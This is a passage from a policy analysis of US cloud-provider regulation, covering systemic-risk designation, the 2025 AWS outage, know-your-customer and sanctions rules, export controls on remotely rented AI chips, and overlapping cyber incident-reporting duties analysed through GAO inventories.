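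Banks have asked regulators to accept similar duties when the regulators lose banks' data. In July 2026 the agencies said they would tell banks within 72 hours about breaches at the agencies. Banks get half that time to report their own. The agencies' promise is in an unenforceable memo, Pape (2026) reported in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*.

### The proposal to designate the largest providers

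Some critics want regulators to supervise the biggest cloud providers directly. Two Democratic members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, proposed this in August 2019 in response to the Capital One breach. In a letter to the Treasury secretary, they asked FSOC to consider designating the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important (Office of Rep. Nydia Velázquez, *Velázquez, Porter Urge FSOC to Oversee Tech Giants*, 2019).

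The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, lets FSOC designate nonbank financial companies (Title I) and "financial market utilities" (Title VIII), which are systems that transfer, clear or settle payments and other financial transactions. Either designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

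Title I almost certainly doesn't reach the largest providers. It covers companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities, or hold at least 85% of their assets in them, and Amazon's other businesses are too large for it to qualify. *The Systemic Importance of Cloud-Based Service Providers to Banks* (Avery, McGrath and Naib, 2019) explained that the lawmakers therefore relied on Title VIII, under which the Federal Reserve would supervise the providers. The Fed could set risk-management standards for a designated utility and would have to examine it at least once a year.

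The argument for designation is that indirect oversight is weak. Regulators now rely heavily on banks to question their providers, but even the largest banks told the Treasury that negotiating with a cloud provider was difficult. No bank can see how many others would fail alongside it. A single supervisor required to examine the provider every year could inspect the shared systems directly instead of asking thousands of customers about them. The Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that platforms such as Amazon's already function as "critical market utilities".

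The law is the biggest obstacle to designating a cloud provider as a financial market utility. Title VIII covers a firm that manages or operates a system for transferring or settling financial transactions among institutions. A cloud provider only rents out the machines on which someone else may run such a system. Designating it would stretch the definition, and the provider would very likely challenge the decision in court. FSOC can also designate payment activities, but that would regulate the financial institutions that carry them out, and it is not clear that a cloud provider would count as one.

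Designation could also be broader than the problem. Most customers of a large provider are not financial firms, yet the Fed would influence systems that all of them share. Title VIII already gives regulators the narrower option of examining a supplier's service if it is integral to a utility that FSOC has designated. And better supervision of Amazon would not have corrected Capital One's configuration. The intruder had scanned Amazon's customers for similar mistakes and found about 30 that she could exploit.

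These objections are stronger against using Title VIII than against direct supervision in general. Congress could write a law for technology suppliers that avoids the awkward definition and limits the supervisor to services that matter to finance. FSOC would still need the missing data on critical uses to show which providers the law should cover.

FSOC discussed the lawmakers' idea in November 2019 but did not act. Chopra later said the council was "actively evaluating" the use of dormant Title VIII powers but gave no specifics, according to Cravath's *Potential FSOC Scrutiny of Big Tech Firms*. The council did not subsequently designate a cloud provider.

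### The October 2025 Amazon outage

On October 20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a failure in its Northern Virginia region. According to Mobile Europe's *AWS fallout*, the service that translates internet names into machine addresses stopped returning correct addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Amazon traced the problem to a hidden flaw in its own automation, not an attack.

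The AWS outage lasted about 15 hours, according to Coyer and Alafriz (2025) in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, though Broadband Breakfast's *Analyst* (2025) puts it at 13. It disrupted more than 2,000 organizations, including banks. Estimates of the cost are much less certain. ProMarket put businesses' losses at $75 million an hour but said the total might reach tens of billions of dollars. Fifteen hours at that rate comes to about $1.1 billion, so the larger figure would have to include a great deal of later or indirect damage.

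The outage lasted long enough to trigger the notification rule wherever it materially disrupted a covered banking service. In those cases, Amazon had to alert the affected banks, and any bank with a serious disruption had to tell its regulator. Regulators could use the banks' notices to see which banks were in trouble and whether the problem was spreading. The notices are confidential, so the public does not know how many banks sent one or how quickly Amazon alerted its customers. A bank whose app had already stopped working would have learned little from an alert that only confirmed the outage, but it would have wanted to know the cause and likely duration.

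Examination might have prevented the outage, so the regulators' record here looks poor. They had for years been able to inspect the services Amazon performs for banks, and the Treasury's 2023 report described two significant failures in the same region in December 2021. Still, an examiner could easily have missed a hidden software flaw that Amazon's own engineers had missed. A fairer criticism is that outsiders cannot tell whether regulators inspected those services.

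Regulators also set no general deadline for a provider to restore service to a bank. The SEC, by contrast, requires stock exchanges and clearing agencies to have plans reasonably designed to restore their most critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption. A bank could ask for a similar promise in its cloud contract, but Coyer and Alafriz found that contracts and insurance offered customers little relief. Smaller firms had little power to negotiate better terms, and insurance policies often paid only after a waiting period.

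A bank could have reduced its exposure by keeping a working copy of its systems in another region. That is expensive, and the Treasury had warned that it might fail if the outage hit a service that several regions share. Pressing banks to prepare for such a failure is probably the most practical use of bank regulators' existing powers, although it does not repair the shared service.

The outage produced more visible pressure in Britain, where it disrupted Lloyds Banking Group. Members of Parliament wrote to the British Treasury the same day about delays in a new system for supervising critical suppliers, according to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* (2025). The government designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others*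 (2026). The European Union, which gives each critical provider a lead overseer, had named 19 technology companies as critical in November 2025.

Three British financial regulators now jointly oversee the four companies, while banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers (International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The British government could use a law written for technology suppliers, so it did not need to argue that a cloud provider was a payment system. The regulators have had this power for only a few months, which is too short to tell whether direct supervision makes long outages rarer.

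## Which customer checks do federal rules require or propose?

None of the five main regimes requires a cloud provider to find out who is renting its machines. The federal rules that come closest are national-security rules. Treasury sanctions, the Justice Department's limits on data transfers, and the Commerce Department's export controls require providers to learn particular facts about some customers. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a much broader rule that would require US providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer who rents their infrastructure, but it has not finalized it.

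### Sanctions screening

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of blocked people and companies that US cloud providers may not deal with. The ban also covers any company in which listed parties together own at least half. For example, a provider must refuse a shipping firm's business if one listed person owns 30% of the firm and another owns 25%. Broader embargoes rule out nearly all customers in some places, such as North Korea.

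The sanctions rules don't generally require a provider to check its customers against OFAC's sanctions list. But OFAC can fine a provider for serving a listed company even if the provider didn't know the company was listed, so in practice providers screen their customers. To do this properly, they need to know a customer's name, location and main owners, but not what the customer runs on the server. A provider that freezes a listed party's property or rejects a transaction because of sanctions must report this to OFAC within 10 business days.

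Screening is harder when a provider sells through other firms. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC almost $3 million over sales of software and services to sanctioned users, many of them in Russia and Crimea. Microsoft often sold through resellers and lacked complete information about the final customers. OFAC also found that Microsoft's screening had missed companies owned by listed parties, as well as some names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

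Checking a name against a list is weaker than verifying that the name is real. The criminal in the earlier example, who rented servers under a false name to attack a hospital, would pass the list check unless the false name happened to match a listed one.

### Americans' data and countries of concern

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers, which took effect in April 2025, is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data away from six "countries of concern", including China and Russia. It also covers companies based in those countries, companies at least half owned by those countries or by other covered parties, and foreigners who live there or work for such companies.

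The rule applies above certain volumes, which are lower for more sensitive data. It covers human genomic data on more than 100 people, health or financial records on more than 10,000, and basic identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers, on more than 100,000. Encrypting the data or removing names does not exempt it.

A provider's duties under the rule depend on what data a customer or supplier can access. Renting an empty server to a Chinese company gives that company no access to Americans' records, so the rule would not normally apply. If the provider also ran an online data marketplace and sold the same company a file of 50,000 Americans' medical records, it would break the rule. The provider may let a Chinese contractor maintain systems that hold such records, but only under CISA's security requirements.

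For an arrangement like the contractor's, the provider has had to verify the other party's identity and ownership since October 2025. It must also know what kinds of data are involved, how much there is, and what the other party will use it for. The provider needs a yearly audit and must keep its records for ten years. These checks cover only parties that might gain access to protected data.

A provider is responsible for what it knew or reasonably should have known. One that stores a customer's encrypted files without knowing what is in them would probably not be liable if the customer later sold the files to a covered company.

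US firms must send the Justice Department a yearly report if they engage in restricted cloud-computing transactions and are at least 25% owned by a country of concern or a covered party. Most providers don't have to send the department regular reports about their customers.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

Commerce's proposal goes back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. The order told Commerce to write rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers, because foreign hackers could rent a server in the United States, launch an attack from an American address and abandon the account before investigators traced it. According to the White House's *Text of a Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2021), Trump issued the order under the national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious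 cyber activity.

Commerce published its proposed rule three years later, on January 29, 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, includes the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule would cover any US person or company that offers IaaS, whatever its size. Free trials and rentals of whole physical machines would count as IaaS.

Each provider would need a written "customer identification program" suited to its size, products and risks. The provider would first determine whether a potential customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is someone who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If they are all US persons, the provider could open the account with no further checks under the rule.

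The definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States. Suppose a startup organized in Delaware has two founders who each own half of it. If one is a German citizen living in Boston, both founders are US persons and the startup is exempt. If the German founder moves to Berlin, the startup has a foreign beneficial owner and the provider has to verify that founder's identity.

A provider would have to ask Americans about themselves too in order to sort its customers this way. The proposal would require "reasonable due diligence" on people who claim to be US persons, because otherwise a foreign hacker could avoid the checks by falsely claiming to be one.

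From foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider would collect at least:

- full legal name, or every name a business uses;
- address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, where it is legally organized and who its beneficial owners are;
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- email address and telephone number;
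- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use.

The provider would then have to verify identities before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. It would also have to specify in its program what happens when verification fails. The provider might refuse the account, or allow limited use under closer monitoring while it keeps trying.

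Providers would hold most of this information themselves, for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The stated purpose is to have records ready when law enforcement asks for them. The program does not require providers to ask what customers plan to do with the machines, so it would identify who rented a server used to attack a hospital but would not necessarily prevent the attack.

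Much of the cost would depend on how a provider signs up customers. A firm that sells to a few hundred companies through a sales team probably collects many of these details already. A firm that lets anyone rent a server within minutes, using a web form and a credit card, would have to slow down sign-ups or buy an automated identity service. It would bear the cost of checking even trial users who never pay.

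### Resellers, certification and the exemption

Many customers rent from a reseller rather than from the company that owns the machines. Under the AGORA text, a US firm that only resells IaaS could adopt the original provider's program by agreement. Commerce has less power over foreign resellers, so the proposal would make the US provider responsible for ensuring that each foreign reseller ran its own program. The provider would have to cut off a foreign reseller that did not run one or made no good-faith effort to prevent abuse.

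Providers would certify to Commerce every year that they had reviewed their programs and updated them for new threats. They would also count the customers they could not verify and record how they handled those customers. That way, Commerce would learn how the checks were working without receiving a list of every foreign customer. Commerce could also inspect a provider's program, and restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign people or countries linked to serious abuse.

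Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran an approved program to deter abuse. Under such a program, the provider would look for "red flags", which the proposal defines as patterns or activities that suggest malicious use. One example might be a new account that starts scanning thousands of other companies' computers for weaknesses.

The exemption is a sensible alternative because a provider can still detect an attack by someone who passed an identity check with a stolen passport. But a careful intruder may do little on the rented server that looks unusual, so the provider could miss the attack. Large providers already have teams that watch for abuse, so they would qualify more easily than small ones.

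### Reports on foreign AI training

The proposal's other main part came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. According to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), that order relied on the same cyber emergency. It told Commerce to make providers report when a foreign person rented computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

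Under the proposal, a provider would report within 15 days of learning about such a transaction. The report would identify the customer and describe the training run, including its expected dates and the estimated number of calculations. Unlike the identification program, this check would require the provider to know something about what the customer was doing.

Commerce left the exact technical definition of these models to later rules. Until it wrote them, the executive order's test included a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A provider can estimate that number from the chips and hours rented, but the bill alone would not show that the customer was training a model, because the customer could be using the same chips to answer chatbot questions or simulate the weather.

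### What remains of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the AI order, on January 20, 2025, but left Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, in place. A March 2025 Federal Register notice continuing the cyber emergency recorded the revocation and still listed the 2021 order among the government's measures.

Commerce could therefore still finalize the identification program, which kept its legal basis. It would probably need a new presidential order or some other authority to require the AI-training reports, which lost theirs. AGORA lists the whole document as a proposal. If Commerce revives it, the department may well ask for new comments, because the market for rented AI chips has changed a lot since early 2024.

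### Export controls on rented chips

Commerce has since moved further on a different problem, Chinese companies' use of American AI chips that they are not allowed to buy. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export controls therefore did not bar data centers from renting to customers in countries where the chips could not be sent without a license.

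An interim final rule narrowed that freedom on November 19, 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the bureau.

The new section, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, regulates the movement and use of chips rather than the rental contract itself. A party needs a license to export an advanced chip, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country, if two conditions hold:

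1. The party knows that the chip will be used in a data center that gives a significant amount of computing power to certain companies.
2. Those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

Suppose a distributor ships 2,000 chips to a data center in Norway and knows that half will serve the Norwegian subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The distributor needs a license because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese. If the data center's operator signs the subsidiary as a customer only after the chips arrive, the operator needs the license instead. The operator also needs one if it rents the chips to a Singapore reseller that it knows will give the subsidiary access to them.

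"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A data center operator that never asks who owns its customers therefore risks being treated as if it knew. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls for "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control, but unlike the 2024 proposal, it doesn't list required documents.

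BIS will decide license applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A provider relying on this exception has to know what the customer is running on its chips, which it could not learn from an ownership check alone.

Some data centers were already renting large amounts of computing power to these companies before the rule appeared. Their operators have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That could be a serious penalty for an operator that needs new chips every year, but less so for one that has all the chips it wants. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

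Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that BIS also makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals to such companies were legal. The 90-day period therefore may not settle questions about a provider's past business.

### How many chips reach the threshold?

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The full-speed version of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

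An H100 has a rating of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them, or roughly 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the 12,000,000 threshold. Nvidia's later B200 has a rating of about 36,000, so 334 would be enough.

The threshold is low compared with the one in Executive Order 14110. Even at their full theoretical 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the executive order counted the total operations in one training run, while TPP measures the capacity available at once, so a company that rented 700 H100s for several years would apparently stay below the new limit.

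Dividing the chips among several buildings doesn't necessarily keep an operator below the threshold, because the rule adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If two linked sites in Norway each provided 400 H100s to Chinese companies, the total would be about 12.7 million and the license requirement would apply. If the sites operated independently, they would be counted separately, at about 6.3 million each.

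How to count several customers is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms would exceed the threshold only if the firms' use is counted together, which is the cautious reading. How to add up capacity is likely to be a major subject of the comments.

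### Chips that never leave the United States

The new license requirement does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States. A license is needed only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and an American manufacturer's sale of a chip for use in Virginia is none of these. The preamble does refer to "data centers, wherever located", which would include one in Virginia if read without that limit.

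The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's use or user "within the same foreign country". Separate guidance from the bureau states that such transfers happen outside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24, but renting them from an American provider's data center in Norway would trigger it.

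The Virginia provider must still comply with sanctions and with older export controls, which restrict US companies from knowingly supporting foreign military intelligence or work on weapons of mass destruction, including through services. But for an ordinary commercial customer from China, no rule in force requires the provider to collect the identity records that the 2024 proposal called for.

A US site linked to a foreign one is a harder case. The US chips would need no license, but their capacity might count toward the total that determines whether the chips at the foreign site need one.

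### Other conditions on exported chips

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that chips for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed. An American provider could therefore equip a Malaysian data center with advanced chips without this license, but would still need one under § 744.24 if it knew the chips would serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

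In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a license to send such chips to a Chinese-headquartered company's data center in any country. Commerce had also begun to require customer verification as a condition for approving some sales. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), certain advanced chips can go to buyers in China if, among other conditions, the recipient follows "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data center does this checking, and BIS may have trouble confirming from Washington that it does so honestly.

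### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer power to regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls. The bill would let BIS act where use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The test concerns access by a foreign person rather than the movement of a chip, so BIS could probably apply it to the 2,000 H100s in Virginia.

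The Remote Access Security Act would not itself create a customer identification program. BIS would first have to write rules, and it could limit them to a few kinds of chips or customers. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, still expects that companies would need to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions to comply. That seems right, because a provider can't refuse access to a prohibited foreign company if it doesn't know who its customers are.

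The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the general idea, but its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A customer could switch to any way of renting the same chips that the definition left out.

The House bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee by May 2026, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page on congress.wiki, an unofficial tracking site. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

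| Measure and status | Who is checked | Who does the checking | Purpose | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions, in force | All customers, in practice | The provider | Keep listed parties and embargoed places from getting services | OFAC: reports of frozen property and refused transactions |
| Justice Department data rule, in force | Parties that might reach Americans' sensitive data | The provider, or another firm sharing the data | Keep the data from countries of concern | Justice Department: reports in certain cases only |
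| November 2026 chip rule, in force | Data center customers with possible headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Chip exporters and data center operators | Limit those companies' use of advanced chips abroad | BIS: license applications; monthly reports under the five-country exemption |
| January 2026 chip rule, in force | Remote users of certain chips sold to China | The recipient in China | Prevent unauthorized remote use | BIS: information in license applications |
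| 2024 identification program, proposed | Foreign IaaS customers and their beneficial owners, after a check on who is foreign | US providers and their foreign resellers | Help investigators trace malicious users | Commerce: yearly certification; customer records stay with the provider unless authorities request them |
| 2024 AI-training reports, proposed; underlying order revoked | Foreign customers training certain large AI models | US providers, with information from foreign resellers | Identify models that could help with cyberattacks | Commerce: a report on each known transaction |
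| Remote Access Security Act, pending | Foreign persons using controlled items remotely | Probably the provider, under later rules | Extend export controls to remote access | BIS: probably license applications |

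## Where do the regimes overlap, and what does the overlap cost?

A provider notices the overlap between regimes most after a break-in, which can start several reporting deadlines within hours. Suppose the provider in the earlier example of the stolen administrator password is a listed company with a Class C FedRAMP certification, follows the program's 2026 incident rules, and has both federal agencies and banks as customers. The intruder got in on Sunday night.

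### One break-in, hour by hour

- **Monday, 8 a.m.** An engineer notices an administrator's account copying files from customers' servers. No deadline has started, because this could still be a colleague doing maintenance.
- **Monday, noon.** Investigators conclude that an outsider is using the administrator's password. The provider now reasonably believes it has had a substantial incident, which would start CISA's 72 hours.
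- **Monday, 2 p.m.** The copied files turn out to include a large amount of one agency's data. The provider rates the incident N3 and has an hour to report it.
- **Monday, 4 p.m.** The intruder has deleted the servers behind a bank's mobile app, and engineers expect the repair to take all night. The provider must alert the bank.
- **Monday, 6 p.m.** The bank decides that the incident is serious and has 36 hours to tell its regulator.
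- **Thursday, 5 p.m.** Two large customers threaten to leave, and the provider's executives judge the incident material. They have four business days to disclose it.
- **Friday, 10 a.m.** The provider pays a ransom for the return of deleted data, which would start CISA's 24 hours for reporting payments.

The two CISA reports are still pending, so the table uses the deadlines in CISA's 2024 proposal.

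| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP incident report | Effect on federal customer data, rated N3 | Monday, 3 p.m.; updates and final report on six-hour deadlines | FedRAMP and each affected agency | Description, timeline, likely effect, recovery plan, agencies affected | No | In force for new 20x applicants; mandatory for Rev5 services from January 1, 2027, with a grace period |
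| Notice to banks | Disruption of a covered service, likely to last four hours | As soon as possible after Monday, 4 p.m. | Each affected bank | No set form | No | In force |
| The bank's own notice | Bank judges the incident serious | Wednesday, 6 a.m. | Bank's main federal regulator | No set form; a phone call is enough | No | In force |
| CIRCIA incident report | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has happened | Thursday, noon; updates later | CISA | Affected systems, weakness, attacker's methods, defenses, effects, response | No | Pending |
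| CIRCIA ransom report | Payment | Saturday, 10 a.m. | CISA | Amount, payment instructions, result | No | Pending |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Company judges the incident material | Wednesday of the next week | SEC and investors | Nature, scope, timing, effect on the business | Yes | In force |
| Item 106 description | End of the financial year | With the annual report | SEC and investors | How the company manages cyber risk; whether it has materially affected the business | Yes | In force |

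The FTC is not included because it has no general incident-reporting requirement. If the provider were already under an order like GoDaddy's, it would also have to report to the FTC within 10 days. State breach-notification laws could require it to notify others if the intruder took personal information.

### Which of these duties duplicate each other?

The provider itself has four incident-reporting duties under separate regimes, which make six pairs.

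| Pair | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP and CISA | Partial duplication, once CISA's rule takes effect | Both reports describe the incident, its effects and the response. CISA would also ask about the attacker's methods and the provider's defenses. |
| CISA and SEC | Conflict, in the weaker sense | CISA's report is confidential, while the SEC filing also informs the intruder. The provider can still comply with both. |
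| FedRAMP and SEC | Overlap | Agencies need to know about their data, and investors about the company's finances. |
| FedRAMP and notice to banks | Overlap | Both warn customers, but different customers with different problems. |
| Notice to banks and CISA | Overlap | Both can cover the same disruption, but a short call satisfies one and a detailed form the other. |
| Notice to banks and SEC | Overlap | The bank wants to know when its app will work again. Investors want to know what the failure will cost. |

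None of the six is a hard conflict. Different deadlines don't conflict either, since a provider that reports to FedRAMP by 3 p.m. on Monday can still report to CISA on Thursday, when it has better information.

Some of the repetition occurs within a single regime. The provider must report the same incident to FedRAMP and to each affected agency, which then informs CISA. Under the pending rule, CISA would hear about the break-in from both the agency and the provider, although only the agency could say how much the stolen files mattered.

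The forms are probably a smaller burden than the decisions behind them. On Monday afternoon the provider has to work out whether the intruder reached federal data, whether a bank's service will be down for four hours, and whether the incident is "substantial". Soon afterward it has to decide whether investors would care. These decisions depend on different facts, which the same few engineers have to supply while trying to remove the intruder.

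### The intrusion into Microsoft's email

Like the invented provider, Microsoft is publicly traded, sells certified cloud services to federal agencies and has many banks as customers. In late November 2023, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. They used the account's permissions to read the email of some employees, including senior executives and members of the security and legal teams.

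Microsoft detected the intrusion on Friday, January 12, 2024, and cut off the hackers' access to the email accounts around January 13. It disclosed the incident in a Form 8-K and a blog post on January 19, four business days after detection, since Monday was a public holiday. No SEC deadline was running, because Microsoft had not judged the incident material. Microsoft said in the filing that it had notified law enforcement and was notifying regulators about access to personal information. CISA said at the time that it was working with the company and knew of no effect on customers' systems.

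That assessment changed on March 8, when Microsoft told investors that the hackers were using what they had stolen to try to get into its source code and internal systems. Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other login details that customers had sent to Microsoft.

CISA issued Emergency Directive 24-02 on April 2 and published it on April 11. It applied to federal civilian agencies because CISA cannot issue such orders to private companies. Agencies whose login details might have been stolen had to replace them immediately. Affected agencies had until April 30 to review their correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and work out what the hackers could do with it. By then Microsoft and CISA had notified every agency whose stolen emails they had identified, but Microsoft was still notifying other customers in June.

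The real case triggered far fewer duties than the invented one. Nothing stopped working, so the bank rule did not apply. FedRAMP's incident reports cover data that agencies put into a certified service, and Microsoft's own corporate mail probably fell outside that definition, even when it contained an agency's password. CISA had not yet proposed its rule. The Form 8-K is the only federal report in the table that Microsoft is publicly known to have filed, and Microsoft filed it before it had to.

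CISA's directive came 74 days after that filing. If the CIRCIA proposal had been in force, Microsoft would probably have had to report to CISA within about three days of detection, and again as it learned more. The agencies might still have waited, because it took time to establish what was in the stolen emails. But the case suggests that a provider can be subject to several overlapping regimes and still have no clear duty to tell a federal customer about a serious loss.

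### What GAO counted

GAO's July 2026 inventory is the broadest attempt to find out how common overlap is. In December 2025, GAO staff searched the online Code of Federal Regulations for terms such as "cybersecurity" and "cyber incident reporting", and added rules from other official documents. They found 117 regulations, issued by 37 agencies, that affect private companies in nine critical-infrastructure sectors.

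Of these regulations, 80 required companies to send a federal agency at least one of three kinds of report. Forty-eight required incident reports, 52 required security plans or other technical information, and 25 required reviews, audits or assessments. Some required more than one kind, so these counts add up to 125.

The regimes that matter most to cloud providers fit into this inventory unevenly:

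| Regime | Treatment in GAO's inventory |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Not listed |
| CISA's CIRCIA rule | Listed as a proposal, but left out of the totals |
| SEC disclosure rule of 2023 | Counted once, under "all sectors", for incident reports and plans |
| FTC | Section 5 not listed; the Safeguards Rule counted under financial services |
| Bank incident-notification rule | Included in three entries under financial services, one for each regulator |
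| Justice Department data rule | Counted under financial services, for plans |

FedRAMP is probably missing because its requirements come mainly from a statute, a White House memo and the program's own rules, which are not in the Code.

Of the 15 entries for the information technology sector, 14 are individual departments' procurement rules and the other is the Federal Communications Commission's labeling program for internet-connected devices. Seven of the 15 require incident reports, but they belong to only five agencies: Education, Housing and Urban Development, Transportation, Veterans Affairs and NASA. A provider with no contracts at those agencies would not have to file any of these reports. Some of the clauses may disappear, because the government was rewriting its procurement rules in June 2026.

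The four counted entries in the "all sectors" group are the SEC's rule, general conditions for federal grants, and two sets of export-control rules. One of the export-control sets covers data centers that apply for trusted status so they can receive controlled chips more easily, and it requires both incident reports and security information.

### From "the same type" to the same report

GAO reports in its summary that 80 of the 117 regulations had the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation. That was almost inevitable, because there were only three broad kinds and each covered at least 25 regulations. For example, a Food and Drug Administration rule on heart devices and a NASA contract clause both count as requiring plans or technical information, but few companies would have to follow both.

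The categories also hide large differences in what companies submit. GAO says the SEC requires listed companies to provide "cybersecurity plans", but Item 106 requires only a public description of how a company manages cyber risk. A provider could not send that description to the State Department in place of a security plan.

Counting by parts of the Code inflates some totals too. The three bank regulators adopted their incident-notification rule together, but each published its own version, so the rule accounts for three of the 15 financial-services entries that require incident reports. A bank normally follows only the version from its main federal regulator.

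Other choices make the inventory too small. GAO left out documents that a company must produce only when a regulator asks for them, which excludes much of what bank examiners collect. It also left out duties that a regulation imposes by referring to another law. It counted only reports to federal agencies, so the provider's alert to the bank would not count as a report in its own right.

GAO calls the regulations only "potentially duplicative", says that classifying them required judgment, and offers the results as a starting point for harmonization. To count the companies that must report the same facts twice, GAO would have needed to trace individual companies' filings.

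In 2020, GAO compared four agencies' data-security rules for states and found conflicts in 49% to 79% of each agency's requirements. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of cloud providers.

### The 2023 Homeland Security inventory

The Department of Homeland Security had made a narrower count in September 2023, covering only incident-reporting requirements. *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* found 45 in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. The department drew on the work of a council of federal agencies that CIRCIA created to coordinate incident reporting.

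The department counted requirements in statutes and regulations, while GAO mostly counted parts of the Code, so the difference between 45 and 48 doesn't show that the number grew over those three years. The two counts are close enough to suggest that there are roughly 50 federal incident-reporting rules, but a typical cloud provider is subject to only a handful of them.

The department's report is more useful on how the rules differ. GAO explains that companies can face different incident definitions, thresholds, deadlines, and content requirements. These differences create work, but they also make it harder to call the reports duplicates. They may explain why CISA found no existing requirement similar enough to qualify for its exception. Alternatively, CISA may have set the standard too high, a complaint the Congressional Research Service attributes to lawmakers and industry groups.

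### What companies told GAO

GAO has also asked companies directly, in four panel discussions that it described in three reports.

The first two panels met in May 2025 and had 12 participants from 12 sectors. GAO chose the participants at random from people who had commented on CISA's proposal or on a White House request for views on harmonization. None worked for a cloud provider. Nick Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Cyber Threat Alliance, represented information technology. He had worked on cyber policy at the White House office that made the request.

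For the next panel, in September 2025, GAO excluded the earlier panelists and went through the remaining comments in random order, looking for someone from each sector. It approached nine sectors and found seven participants. Stephanie Kiel of Google represented information technology.

The fourth panel met in July 2026, and GAO published its report on September 28. The panel had six participants, two each from energy, financial services and health care, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. They told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much more difficult, Geller (2026) reported in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*.

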